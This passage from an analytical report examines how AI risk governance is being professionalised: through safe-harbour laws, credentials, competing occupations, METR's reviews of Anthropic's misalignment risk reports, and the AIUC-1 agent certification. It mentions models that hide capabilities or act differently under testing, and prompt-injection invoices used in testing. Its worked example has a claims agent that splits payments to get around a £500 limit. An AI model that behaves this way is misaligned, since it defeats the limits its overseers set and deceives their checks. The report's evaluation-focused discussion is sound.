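This does not prove that deference decided the cases, since a judge who had already made up their mind might mention a complaint procedure to strengthen the opinion. Krieger and colleagues replied that the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so conservative judges looking for an excuse to side with employers could not fully explain it. They added that the link also held in 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a case without a trial. In those rulings, judges must read the evidence in the employee's favour, so they should not have been drawing conclusions from the employer's procedures.

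The second reply seems weaker than the first. Judges with crowded dockets have reasons to end weak cases early, and if an employee's lawyer never challenged the procedure, the judge had little to examine. The study also could not show which employers had discriminated. It gives good evidence that judges often accepted procedures without checking them, but weaker evidence about how many cases they decided wrongly as a result.

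American courts can also hold a company liable even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that did only what every other developer did. Courts have traditionally treated doctors differently, largely letting their customary practice define reasonable care. If AI governance becomes a recognised profession, its members may ask for similar treatment.

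Which of these approaches courts take to AI will probably depend on how much they can observe directly. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power and when they had to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's motive. A judge can easily establish whether a boat had a radio, but it is much harder to see whether a company took reasonable care before it released a model. The company's risk register and impact assessments will be among the few things a judge can read.

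### Harassment procedures became standard before anyone tested them

Workplace measures against sexual harassment began as professional advice, became part of a legal defence, and were eventually studied for their results. American courts began to accept in the late 1970s that harassment could be illegal discrimination. The Supreme Court agreed in 1986, in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson*, but declined to rule that having a complaint procedure was enough to protect an employer. The bank's procedure apparently required the employee to complain to her supervisor, who was the man she accused.

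Employers kept adopting such procedures anyway. Dobbin and Kelly (2007), in *How to Stop Harassment*, found that personnel experts drove the change by convincing executives that complaint procedures and training, which their profession already used, would reduce legal risk. They report that the procedures spread "despite negative reviews from lawyers". Employers who consulted personnel experts were more likely to adopt them, while those who consulted lawyers were less likely. Adoption still increased with each landmark in harassment law.

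Dobbin reports in *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* that by 1997, 95% of American companies had complaint procedures and 75% had mandatory training. The Supreme Court gave these measures firm legal value only in 1998, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. The decisions created a defence for employers when a supervisor harassed an employee but did not dismiss, demote or otherwise formally penalise them. The employer had to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered. An anti-harassment policy with a complaint procedure became the usual way to show reasonable care.

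A written policy was not always enough for the Court. Boca Raton lost because it had never given its harassment policy to many of the lifeguards who needed it. But the justices had no strong evidence on whether such a policy would reduce harassment even if everyone knew about it.

Two decades later, in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) tested whether such programmes work. Harassment is hard to count, since many victims never report it and a good programme may increase reports, so they measured the number of women managers instead. Women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so this number should rise after a company introduces a programme that works. Dobbin and Kalev followed 805 companies over 32 years and compared how the number changed after companies introduced different programmes.

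The number of women managers fell after employers introduced complaint procedures. It also fell after training for all employees, which mostly told people what was forbidden and treated men as likely offenders. It rose after training for managers, which taught them to notice trouble and step in. Programmes tended to do better where more managers were already women, though some groups of women lost ground in those workplaces.

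Dobbin and Kalev explain the falls by arguing that complaints often lead to retaliation and seldom satisfy the person who complained, which fits what surveys of complainants have found. Their evidence is indirect, because the number of women managers can change for reasons unrelated to harassment, and companies chose when to start a programme, perhaps because they already had a problem. The study also doesn't show that employees would be better off with nowhere to complain. But it does show that two very common practices had no demonstrated benefit on this measure, while manager training, which is similar to one of them, seemed to help. Employers had spent decades putting all these practices in place without knowing which ones worked.

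The comparison with AI credentials is incomplete because neither study measured what certification exams contributed. Personnel experts spread these procedures through advice, articles and consulting, so a profession can evidently make an untested practice standard without an exam. An exam could speed this up by teaching everyone the same practice, or slow it down if the issuer asked for evidence first. Studies may also come sooner in AI, because a company can often test a safeguard on a model in days, while Dobbin and Kalev needed decades of employment records.

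### Safe harbours and presumptions in AI law

Judges gave harassment procedures legal value after employers had adopted them. Legislators working on AI have sometimes given frameworks legal value in advance, by writing them into law. They have used several legal devices, which differ in strength. A safe harbour protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named standard or procedure. It is often an affirmative defence, which the organisation must raise and prove. A presumption is more generous, because a court or regulator assumes that the organisation complied unless someone else shows that it did not.

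Information security offers a precedent. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The company does not have to show that the programme would have prevented a typical breach.

| Law | What it refers to | What a company can gain |
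|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised AI risk framework | A defence, if its own internal review discovered the violation |
| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | A defence, if it also found and cured the violation |
| EU AI Act (2024) | European harmonised standards | A presumption that a high-risk system meets the requirements the standard covers |

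Texas's act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of intentional abuses, such as building an AI system in order to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Its safe harbour requires a company to have discovered the violation, which makes it narrower than the protection for following NIST that lawyers often describe. Discovery through an internal review counts if the company substantially complies with the NIST profile or a similar framework. Discovery through user feedback or adversarial testing (also called red teaming) counts even if the company follows no framework. The act therefore gives companies a reason to look for faults as well as to keep records.

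Colorado's 2024 act relied more on frameworks. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using these systems needed a risk management programme, and the act named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guides to whether the programme was reasonable. If a company fulfilled this and its other duties, which included impact assessments, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. In August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

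The EU AI Act has the strongest mechanism of the three. It sets broadly worded requirements for high-risk systems, covering areas such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. European standards bodies are meant to fill in the details. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must demonstrate compliance without that presumption. For some biometric systems, the provider must also use an outside assessor, which it could avoid by following the standard.

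Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give an organisation a legal presumption that it complies with the EU AI Act, because the standard covers the organisation's procedures, while the act addresses the safety of each system and its effects on people's rights. The European standards bodies have therefore been drafting a separate quality management standard.

Most of the act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, because the standards were unfinished, the Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. When a legal presumption of conformity depends on a standard, legislators have to wait for a committee to agree on it. One benefit of the delay is that no immature standard has become the default just because a deadline arrived.

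For frontier AI, the rules leave more to developers. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Until harmonised standards exist, developers can rely on the code to show that they meet their duties, though following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The last category could include whatever the industry agrees on. But because the act mainly requires disclosure, outsiders can read what a developer counts as best practice and criticise it.

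### Laws name frameworks but not personal credentials

None of these laws requires anyone to hold an AIGP, an AAISM or any other personal credential in AI risk. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As adopted, it also requires measures to give staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission has said in its published answers on the literacy rule that no certificate is needed and that an organisation can keep its own record of training. Directive 8570, by contrast, listed the exams by name.

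A credential can still gain legal weight indirectly. A company that must show its staff are competent will find it easier to produce certificates than to describe in detail what each person can do. If a case goes to court, the expert witness who explains what careful companies normally do may well hold one of these credentials or teach courses for one.

Certified people may have more influence through how they interpret the frameworks. NIST's framework calls for organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their AI risks, but lets them decide how. It does not specify how many days of red teaming are enough, or who should be able to stop a release. A law that rewards "substantial" compliance with it therefore largely leaves companies to work out what compliance means, much as the Civil Rights Act did in 1964, and they will ask their governance staff to do this. Staff who trained for the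 AIGP will have learned more about general governance tasks than about the framework, so they are likely to document those tasks in the file that a regulator eventually reads.

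## Which occupations are taking over AI risk work

The staff who interpret a framework like NIST's mostly learned their methods in another job. A company may pick its privacy lawyer, security manager or internal auditor to oversee its AI systems. A company that builds frontier models may also bring in machine-learning researchers to test them. These people would look for different faults in the same system, so the choice between them affects which practices become standard, perhaps as much as the wording of any exam.

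### How occupations compete for a kind of work

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that occupations compete for control of particular kinds of work, which he called jurisdictions. He studied occupations together because one usually gains work either by taking it from another or by claiming a new task that no occupation controls yet. AI risk work is a new task of this kind.

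Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis classifies a client's messy situation as a type of case the profession knows. Treatment is what the profession does about that type of case, and inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the link is unclear. Two professions can diagnose the same person differently, as when a doctor sees a heavy drinker as ill and a priest sees a sinner. The profession that persuades other people of its diagnosis usually gets to supply the treatment.

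Abstract ideas help an occupation claim new problems. The auditing term "controls" covers a locked warehouse, a second signature on a cheque and a filter on a chatbot. An auditor new to chatbots can therefore describe one in familiar terms, whether or not those terms capture what is dangerous about it.

Occupations claim control over work in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. The main AI statutes require no personal credential, so the law does little to settle which occupations do AI risk work. Companies have also left this open. In a White House accord on superintelligence, they pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That wording could cover both accountants and machine-learning researchers.

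Abbott's theory is better at explaining which occupation gets the work than which one should. An occupation can win work because its diagnosis is correct, as doctors did with many infections.

### What four occupations look for

| Occupation | A problem | Evidence | A finished job |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and financial auditors | A control is missing or did not work as described | Records, logs, interviews and samples of transactions | A signed report that compares the organisation with set criteria |
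| Security managers | Somebody could attack the system, misuse it or steal its data | Threat models, security tests and records of incidents | The remaining risk is within a limit that senior managers accept |
| Privacy lawyers | The company may break a law, a contract or a promise to the people whose data it uses | Legal texts, contracts and maps of where data goes | An approved assessment and a documented legal basis |
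| Machine-learning evaluators | A model can do something dangerous, or tends to | Experiments on the model and transcripts of its behaviour | An estimate of the risk, with the reasons it may be wrong |

Auditors depend on criteria that someone else has written, such as a standard or the audited company's own policy. Auditors work well where good criteria exist, and accountants are already moving towards such criteria in AI. Their American institute, the AICPA, has a partnership with AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard.

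Security managers already expect an opponent, which is an advantage in AI risk work. But they are used to human opponents, and a model that conceals its capabilities is less familiar. They also tend to measure risk as a loss to their own organisation. A board can reasonably accept the risk of its website going down for a day, but it has less right to accept a risk that falls mostly on outsiders.

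Privacy lawyers and the governance staff who work with them usually consider a job finished when the file is complete. In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, an opinion piece published by IAPP in November 2026, Houlihan recommended connecting every use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence for its approval. Privacy specialists are also moving into audit. At an IAPP conference, Bowman, van der Zwan and César taught colleagues in *Audit-Ready AI* how to audit an AI programme, covering its timeline, scope and documents. All three held privacy credentials as well as the AIGP.

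Evaluators run experiments, but they also use other evidence. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it drew on outside research, its own measurement of the model's abilities, passages missing from the public report, and Anthropic's answers to about two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Auditors also question management, but they are less used to measuring what a model can do, and that measurement goes out of date when the next model arrives.

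### How entry requirements carry old habits over

People qualify for ISACA's AI credentials through existing professions. At its launch, the AAIA was open to CISA holders, and to Certified Internal Auditors (CIAs) and CPAs who worked in IT audit or advisory roles.

When ISACA announced the credential, it cited research finding that people who audit AI need to understand the underlying models, data science, statistics and mathematics. But every qualification it accepted for entry was in auditing or accounting. An accountant in an IT advisory role could apply without ever having trained a model, while a researcher who had tested models for ten years would first have to earn one of those qualifications.

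A good argument for this is that a candidate who already knows how to choose a sample and question a manager's explanation can spend the preparation time on AI. The AAIA exam tests AI operations, including how developers manage data and test systems. But one of its three domains covers auditors' use of AI in their own work, such as planning audits and writing reports. That domain tests whether candidates are up-to-date auditors and measures little of their ability to find a dangerous model.

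The AAISM is open to holders of the CISM or CISSP, and its domains are governance and programme management, risk management, and technologies and controls. John Pouey, a risk analyst quoted by ISACA, said the credential would help managers fit AI controls into "existing frameworks in place for traditional information security". Like the AAIR's use of existing risk registers, this approach works better for familiar faults than for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

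At an October 2026 event that Maundrill covered, ISACA predicted that AI would take over most technical tasks and that professionals would concentrate on governance, monitoring and final decisions. This may well happen, given how quickly AI is improving at technical work. The forecast is also convenient for ISACA, because it centers the field's future on the auditing and governance work its members already do.

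Privacy professionals' habits can carry over into AI risk work even when a certification doesn't require a privacy background. Anyone may take the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) exam, for example, but most members of its exam board also hold privacy credentials.

### One AI agent, three examinations

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle small claims. The agent reads customers' emails and documents, looks up their policies and pays claims of up to £500. It must pass larger claims to a human.

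A controls auditor first checks who set the £500 payment limit, who can change it, and whether the payment software enforces it or it appears only in the agent's instructions. The auditor then samples 60 payments from the last quarter and compares each with the limit and the log. All 60 are below £500, but two have no log entry. The auditor reports the missing entries, a manager promises to fix the logging by March, and the auditor checks in April that it works.

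A privacy lawyer starts with the documents that customers send. Many contain medical details, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to have a special justification for using them. The lawyer finds that the agent reads whole medical files when it needs only the invoice, and that the contract lets the supplier keep copies. Refused claims may also be a problem, because the GDPR restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. The insurer limits what the agent can read, renegotiates the contract and lets customers ask for a human decision. The lawyer then approves the impact assessment, which lists the £500 limit as a safeguard.

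A capability evaluator tests a copy of the agent with invented customers and tries to make it misbehave. Some test invoices contain hidden instructions to pay a stranger. Others are genuine-looking claims for £900 from a customer who needs the money urgently. In 4 of 200 such runs, the agent pays £450 twice instead of asking a human. The evaluator reports a rate of 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 5%, and warns that the agent might act differently with real customers.

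The auditor missed this problem because each half-payment in the sample was within the limit. An experienced auditor might have caught it, since employees have long split purchases to stay within spending limits. If the agent split 2% of large claims in real use, an auditor who checked 60 large claims, rather than 60 payments, would have about a 70% chance of including at least one split claim. The evaluator had no reason to ask whether the agent should be reading medical files. The lawyer's assessment relied on a limit that the lawyer never tested.

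The insurer would be best off with all three, but it may pay for only one. If most insurers pay for the same one, its methods will become standard practice and the faults it tends to miss will be common across the industry.

### What happened when privacy became a profession

Privacy work went through a similar contest a generation ago, and scholars disagree about the result. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan gave the favourable account in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Spain, France and Britain. In the United States, where the law on paper was weak, they found influential officers who advised top management and worked with product design teams. These officers asked what customers would expect a company to do with their data, as well as what the law required.

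Bamberger and Mulligan thought vague law had contributed to this. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" conduct without defining it in advance, so companies needed someone who could anticipate trouble. Breach notification laws and contact with other privacy professionals also strengthened privacy officers' position. In France and Spain, privacy work more often meant satisfying the regulator's formal requirements.

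For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and others who built products, and found that privacy officers' broad ideas about privacy seldom reached them. Many engineers thought of privacy as giving users notice or as data security. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he applied Edelman's theory of how organisations shape the law that governs them, and argued that policies, assessments and audit trails had come to substitute for protecting people. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), he added that even sincere privacy staff often ended up serving their employers' interest in collecting data.

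Both accounts may be accurate, because they drew on different people. A chief privacy officer whom colleagues admire is likely to describe an ambitious programme, while an engineer with a deadline is more likely to remember filling in a form. Waldman's evidence seems more useful for judging results, since engineers decide what data a product collects. But neither scholar measured whether companies with stronger privacy departments harmed fewer people.

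The dispute matters for AI because the same association, IAPP, is involved. IAPP extended its mission beyond privacy about a year after it hired Casovan to lead an AI governance centre, according to its *What makes an AI governance professional*. Bamberger and Mulligan's findings suggest that AI governance staff could do a lot of good if they work closely with product teams and have senior support. If Waldman is right, the first thing to check is whether the engineers who train and deploy models ever change anything because of an impact assessment.

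### Lawyers and cybersecurity

In *Blessed Are The Lawyers, For They Shall Inherit Cybersecurity* (2021), Daniel Woods and Aaron Ceross described a later case. They argued that as breaches brought more lawsuits, regulators and duties to notify customers, lawyers gained increasing control over a field that computer scientists had considered their own. Because breaches had become legal problems as well as technical ones, nobody had to show that lawyers were better at preventing attacks.

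After a breach, an American company often calls a law firm first, and the firm hires the technical investigators so that their findings may count as confidential legal advice. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from putting recommendations in writing or producing a full report. A written explanation of what went wrong helps the engineers who must fix it, but it can also help the people suing the company.

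AI developers could face the same conflict. If lawyers take charge of incidents involving AI agents, they may advise a company to leave its most useful findings out of the record. That would be proper, since their job is to defend the company. But other developers would have less evidence to learn from, which would be a serious loss in a young field.

### How METR judged Anthropic's risk report

Evaluators need no credential to review a frontier developer. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). No law or professional rule required the three reviewers to pass an exam or join a register.

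That section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion with eight main claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that they are "very unlikely" to have severe, widespread misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Some of the eight rest on further claims about past models, training and monitoring. No standard specifies how much evidence "very unlikely" requires, or how a reviewer should combine several such judgements.

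Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They thought this was due mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

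A management-system auditor would have answered an easier question, such as whether Anthropic holds regular risk reviews and keeps records of them. The METR reviewers tried to answer the question that matters to outsiders, but other experts could have read the same report and disagreed with them.

METR also judges a risk separately from the client's argument about it. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) judged that one section did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. Financial auditors may also look for other evidence, but they follow professional standards on when they have enough to give an opinion, while METR had to decide that for itself.

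Even with a threshold set in advance, people still had to use judgement. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because developers make few claims precise enough to verify and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Cotra thinks outside investigators should instead form hypotheses and look for evidence, "like doing science". In Abbott's terms, this is also a claim to jurisdiction, because Cotra describes the problem as one that researchers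 know how to handle. The argument still seems right for the most capable models, but it is less persuasive for the insurer's payment log, which an auditor can check today.

### What older professions have that evaluators lack

Auditors can reply that good judgement is not enough when the reviewer knows the client well. In the United States, people who audit a listed company may not own its shares, and the lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years. Auditors must keep working papers clear enough that an experienced colleague with no connection to the audit can follow them. A regulator inspects those papers and can fine auditors or ban them from the work.

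AI evaluators have no independence rules as strong as those for accountants. In a September 2026 polemic, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that METR staff would probably have to withdraw if accountants' rules applied to them. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end its access at will. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that other critics object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good.

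Gyges is right that goodwill is a poor substitute for rules. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially independent of it, but it wrote those criteria and can change them. No outside body can disqualify an evaluator, though some people have proposed accrediting frontier auditors. The criticism of METR's size is weaker, because hiring a much bigger accounting firm would help only if its staff could tell when a model is faking good behaviour. Anthropic also requires that kind of knowledge. It has engaged the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, so established firms may yet develop this expertise.

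Cotra instead proposes publishing the evidence evaluators relied on, so that other scientists can spot a careless or overly friendly review without a disciplinary board. This works only as far as the developer allows publication. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), defended the redactions to a parliamentary committee on commercial grounds, but accepted that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

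Financial auditors have partly solved this problem. Like evaluators, they keep clients' secrets, but an inspector with legal authority can read their working papers. Evaluators could adopt the same arrangement without giving up their experiments or scientific approach. The inspector would still need to understand machine learning.

### How far the work is dividing up

Abbott described several ways that occupations settle contests over work. One occupation may take all the work, or control others who do part of it, as doctors long did with nurses. Several may also divide the work. Recent research on AI governance suggests a division, although the occupations have not agreed on the boundaries.

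To find out who does AI governance work, Casovan and IAPP combined four years of their own job and salary surveys with public job descriptions, collected from January to July 2026, that explicitly asked for AI governance. They divide the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. The resulting AI Governance Skills Framework covers executives and professional roles separately. Casovan calls AI governance a "team sport" and found that many of the roles overlap.

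The framework describes what employers ask for, so it can't be used to determine which arrangement prevents harm. IAPP also intends to use the classification as a baseline for its training, and an association that names the jobs in a field is well placed to sell courses for them. A European agreement, CWA 18398, sets out competing profiles of AI professionals. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* matches those profiles to another list of skills.

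The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worked with the UK government to study a narrower group, people who audit AI systems. They found that every auditor needs to know about risks and how to reduce them, law and ethics, and the sector where the system operates. Auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. People who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

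Training for any one of the four occupations leaves out some of these skills. The researchers found that the AIGP and courses in security, data science, software engineering and internal audit might each supply some of them, but that newcomers had no clear route into AI auditing. Relevant courses were expensive and often of little practical use, so assurance firms relied on training their own staff. An auditor's idea of good practice may therefore depend on the first firm that hired them. The UK government wants its planned consortium to help write a common skills framework, and has suggested auditing as the first specialism to certify.

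## How payment and sponsorship influence what is certified

The company being audited usually pays for the audit. Money can also influence a certificate at earlier stages, since companies that sell AI products help write the standards for them, and the bodies that run professional exams collect a fee from each candidate. A certificate can still have value despite these interests, but each makes a different kind of mistake more likely.

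### What evidence would show influence

Sellers help write standards partly because they know the technology. UiPath, which sells software that automates office work, announced in November 2025 that it had become a founding technical contributor to AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents (UiPath, 2025). In March 2026, it announced that its own agents had earned AIUC-1 certification (UiPath, 2026). This sequence is weak evidence of favorable treatment, because a company that understands a standard well should find it easier to pass.

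The drafting record would provide more evidence. If it showed that contributors had opposed a test their own products would fail, and that the test had then disappeared, that would be a sign of influence. An outsider could also give certified agents from contributors and from other companies a test that neither group had seen, and compare their failure rates.

Exam issuers collect more fees when more candidates sit their exams, which gives them a reason to widen eligibility. They have less reason to pass everyone, since candidates who fail may pay to try again, and employers would soon stop valuing an exam that nobody failed. Fees probably give issuers more reason to launch new exams and to keep topics that their courses already cover. ISACA's decision to open its AI audit exam to accountants from more countries is consistent with a commercial motive, but those accountants may also be as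 well prepared as the earlier candidates. Better evidence of a commercial motive would be a pass mark that fell whenever enrolment did, with no new study of the job to support the change.

Critics of the auditee-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays its own checker, often cite disasters. An assessor certified the American retailer Target as compliant with the payment-card industry's security standard shortly before its 2013 data breach. In 2024 the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which investigated a deadly fire in a London tower block, criticised both manufacturers of building products and bodies that had certified those products.

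Cases like these show that something certified can still be seriously unsafe, but they are weaker evidence of why. The assessor may have gone easy on a client, but the company's network may also have changed after the assessment, or the standard may not have covered the weakness that attackers used. A manufacturer could mislead an honest tester by sending an unrepresentative sample. Lists of disasters also leave out the certified companies that had no trouble.

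To show that payment biases auditors, a researcher needs an independent measurement to compare with the auditor's report. Because careless companies may also seek out lenient auditors, the best test would randomly vary who chooses and pays the auditor. Four economists ran such a test in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up a system of private environmental audits for heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state's pollution board. The board could fine a plant, cut off its electricity or close it.

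The auditors already had credentials. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the board recertified teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

These safeguards did not work well, and one sign was the low price of audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

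With the board's cooperation, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, into a reformed scheme for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
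- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

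The researchers also had colleges recheck some plants under the old scheme, without telling the auditors. At those plants, auditors had reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

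The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once and reported more honestly at plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the reformed scheme. Some misreporting remained. Auditors in the reformed scheme still put 39% of their particle readings in the range just below the limit, while only 14% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

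Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from honest reports, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far over the limit.

This is unusually strong evidence because it follows a change in auditors' incentives through to the harm that the audits were meant to reduce. It does not show that payment alone was responsible, since the four parts were introduced together, and Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-measured, and a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business if plants could choose whom to hire. The evidence also does not show that the effects would be as large in another country or industry.

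The back-check may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can rerun a sample of tests on the same version of an agent and see whether the failure rates agree. Judgements, such as whether a company's oversight is adequate, are much harder to re-measure because two honest reviewers may disagree. A dishonest auditor therefore has less opportunity to cheat when an AI certification relies on repeatable tests than when it relies on documents, provided that someone repeats the tests.

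### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is a standard from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many deal with faults particular to agents, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

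According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the client's policies and technical safeguards with the standard, then works with the client to fill the gaps. It then attacks the agent with realistic scenarios to see, for example, whether the agent leaks data or uses its tools unsafely. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. Schellman was the first firm AIUC approved as an auditor.

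In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certifications for years, described how many of these roles AIUC holds.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Approve auditors | AIUC |
| Help the client fill gaps | AIUC |
| Test the agent | AIUC |
| Review documents and other evidence | An approved auditor whom the client chooses |
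| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Arrange insurance | AIUC |
| Pay insurance claims | An outside insurer |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations share these roles, and an outside accreditor such as UKAS checks the certifiers. AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor, and AIUC has been approving more auditors itself. It provisionally approved Coalfire in May (Coalfire, 2026) and approved Sensiba, an accounting firm, in November (Sensiba, 2026). BSI now sells AIUC-1 audits alongside its ISO/IEC 42001 work.

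Schellman describes itself as "an independent assessor only", with no consulting work that could bias its findings. That may well be true of Schellman, but AIUC both helps clients prepare and tests them. A company may find it awkward to fail a client it has just advised on safeguards. The client may also learn to block the kinds of attack in AIUC's library while remaining vulnerable to other kinds.

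Auditors also have a commercial interest in a certificate's reputation. Fieldguide (2026), which sells a software platform for auditors, announced its AIUC-1 certification with a quotation from Schellman's chief executive praising the platform's "rigorous technical testing". Auditors can use the same platform to audit other companies against AIUC-1. A firm that publicly praises a client will find it harder to criticise that client at the next audit, though none of this shows that the test was easy.

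The people behind AIUC-1 include buyers of AI agents as well as sellers. The standard's consortium has more than 250 heads of security and other security leaders from large American companies, according to KPMG's announcement of its own AIUC-1 certification. Many of them work for companies that buy agents, and a buyer whose own data could leak has good reason to want a strict test. Buyers have less reason to press for controls against harm to people outside the company. Endorsements can also come from organisations that helped to write the standard. KPMG credits the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE with helping to develop AIUC-1, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added it to its public registry of certifications in June.

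Zeltser points out that clients can also influence the result because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which lets them choose which agent to certify and which tools and data the audit covers. A company could certify a cautious customer-service agent and then advertise the certificate to buyers of a different agent. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent and model versions the auditor examined.

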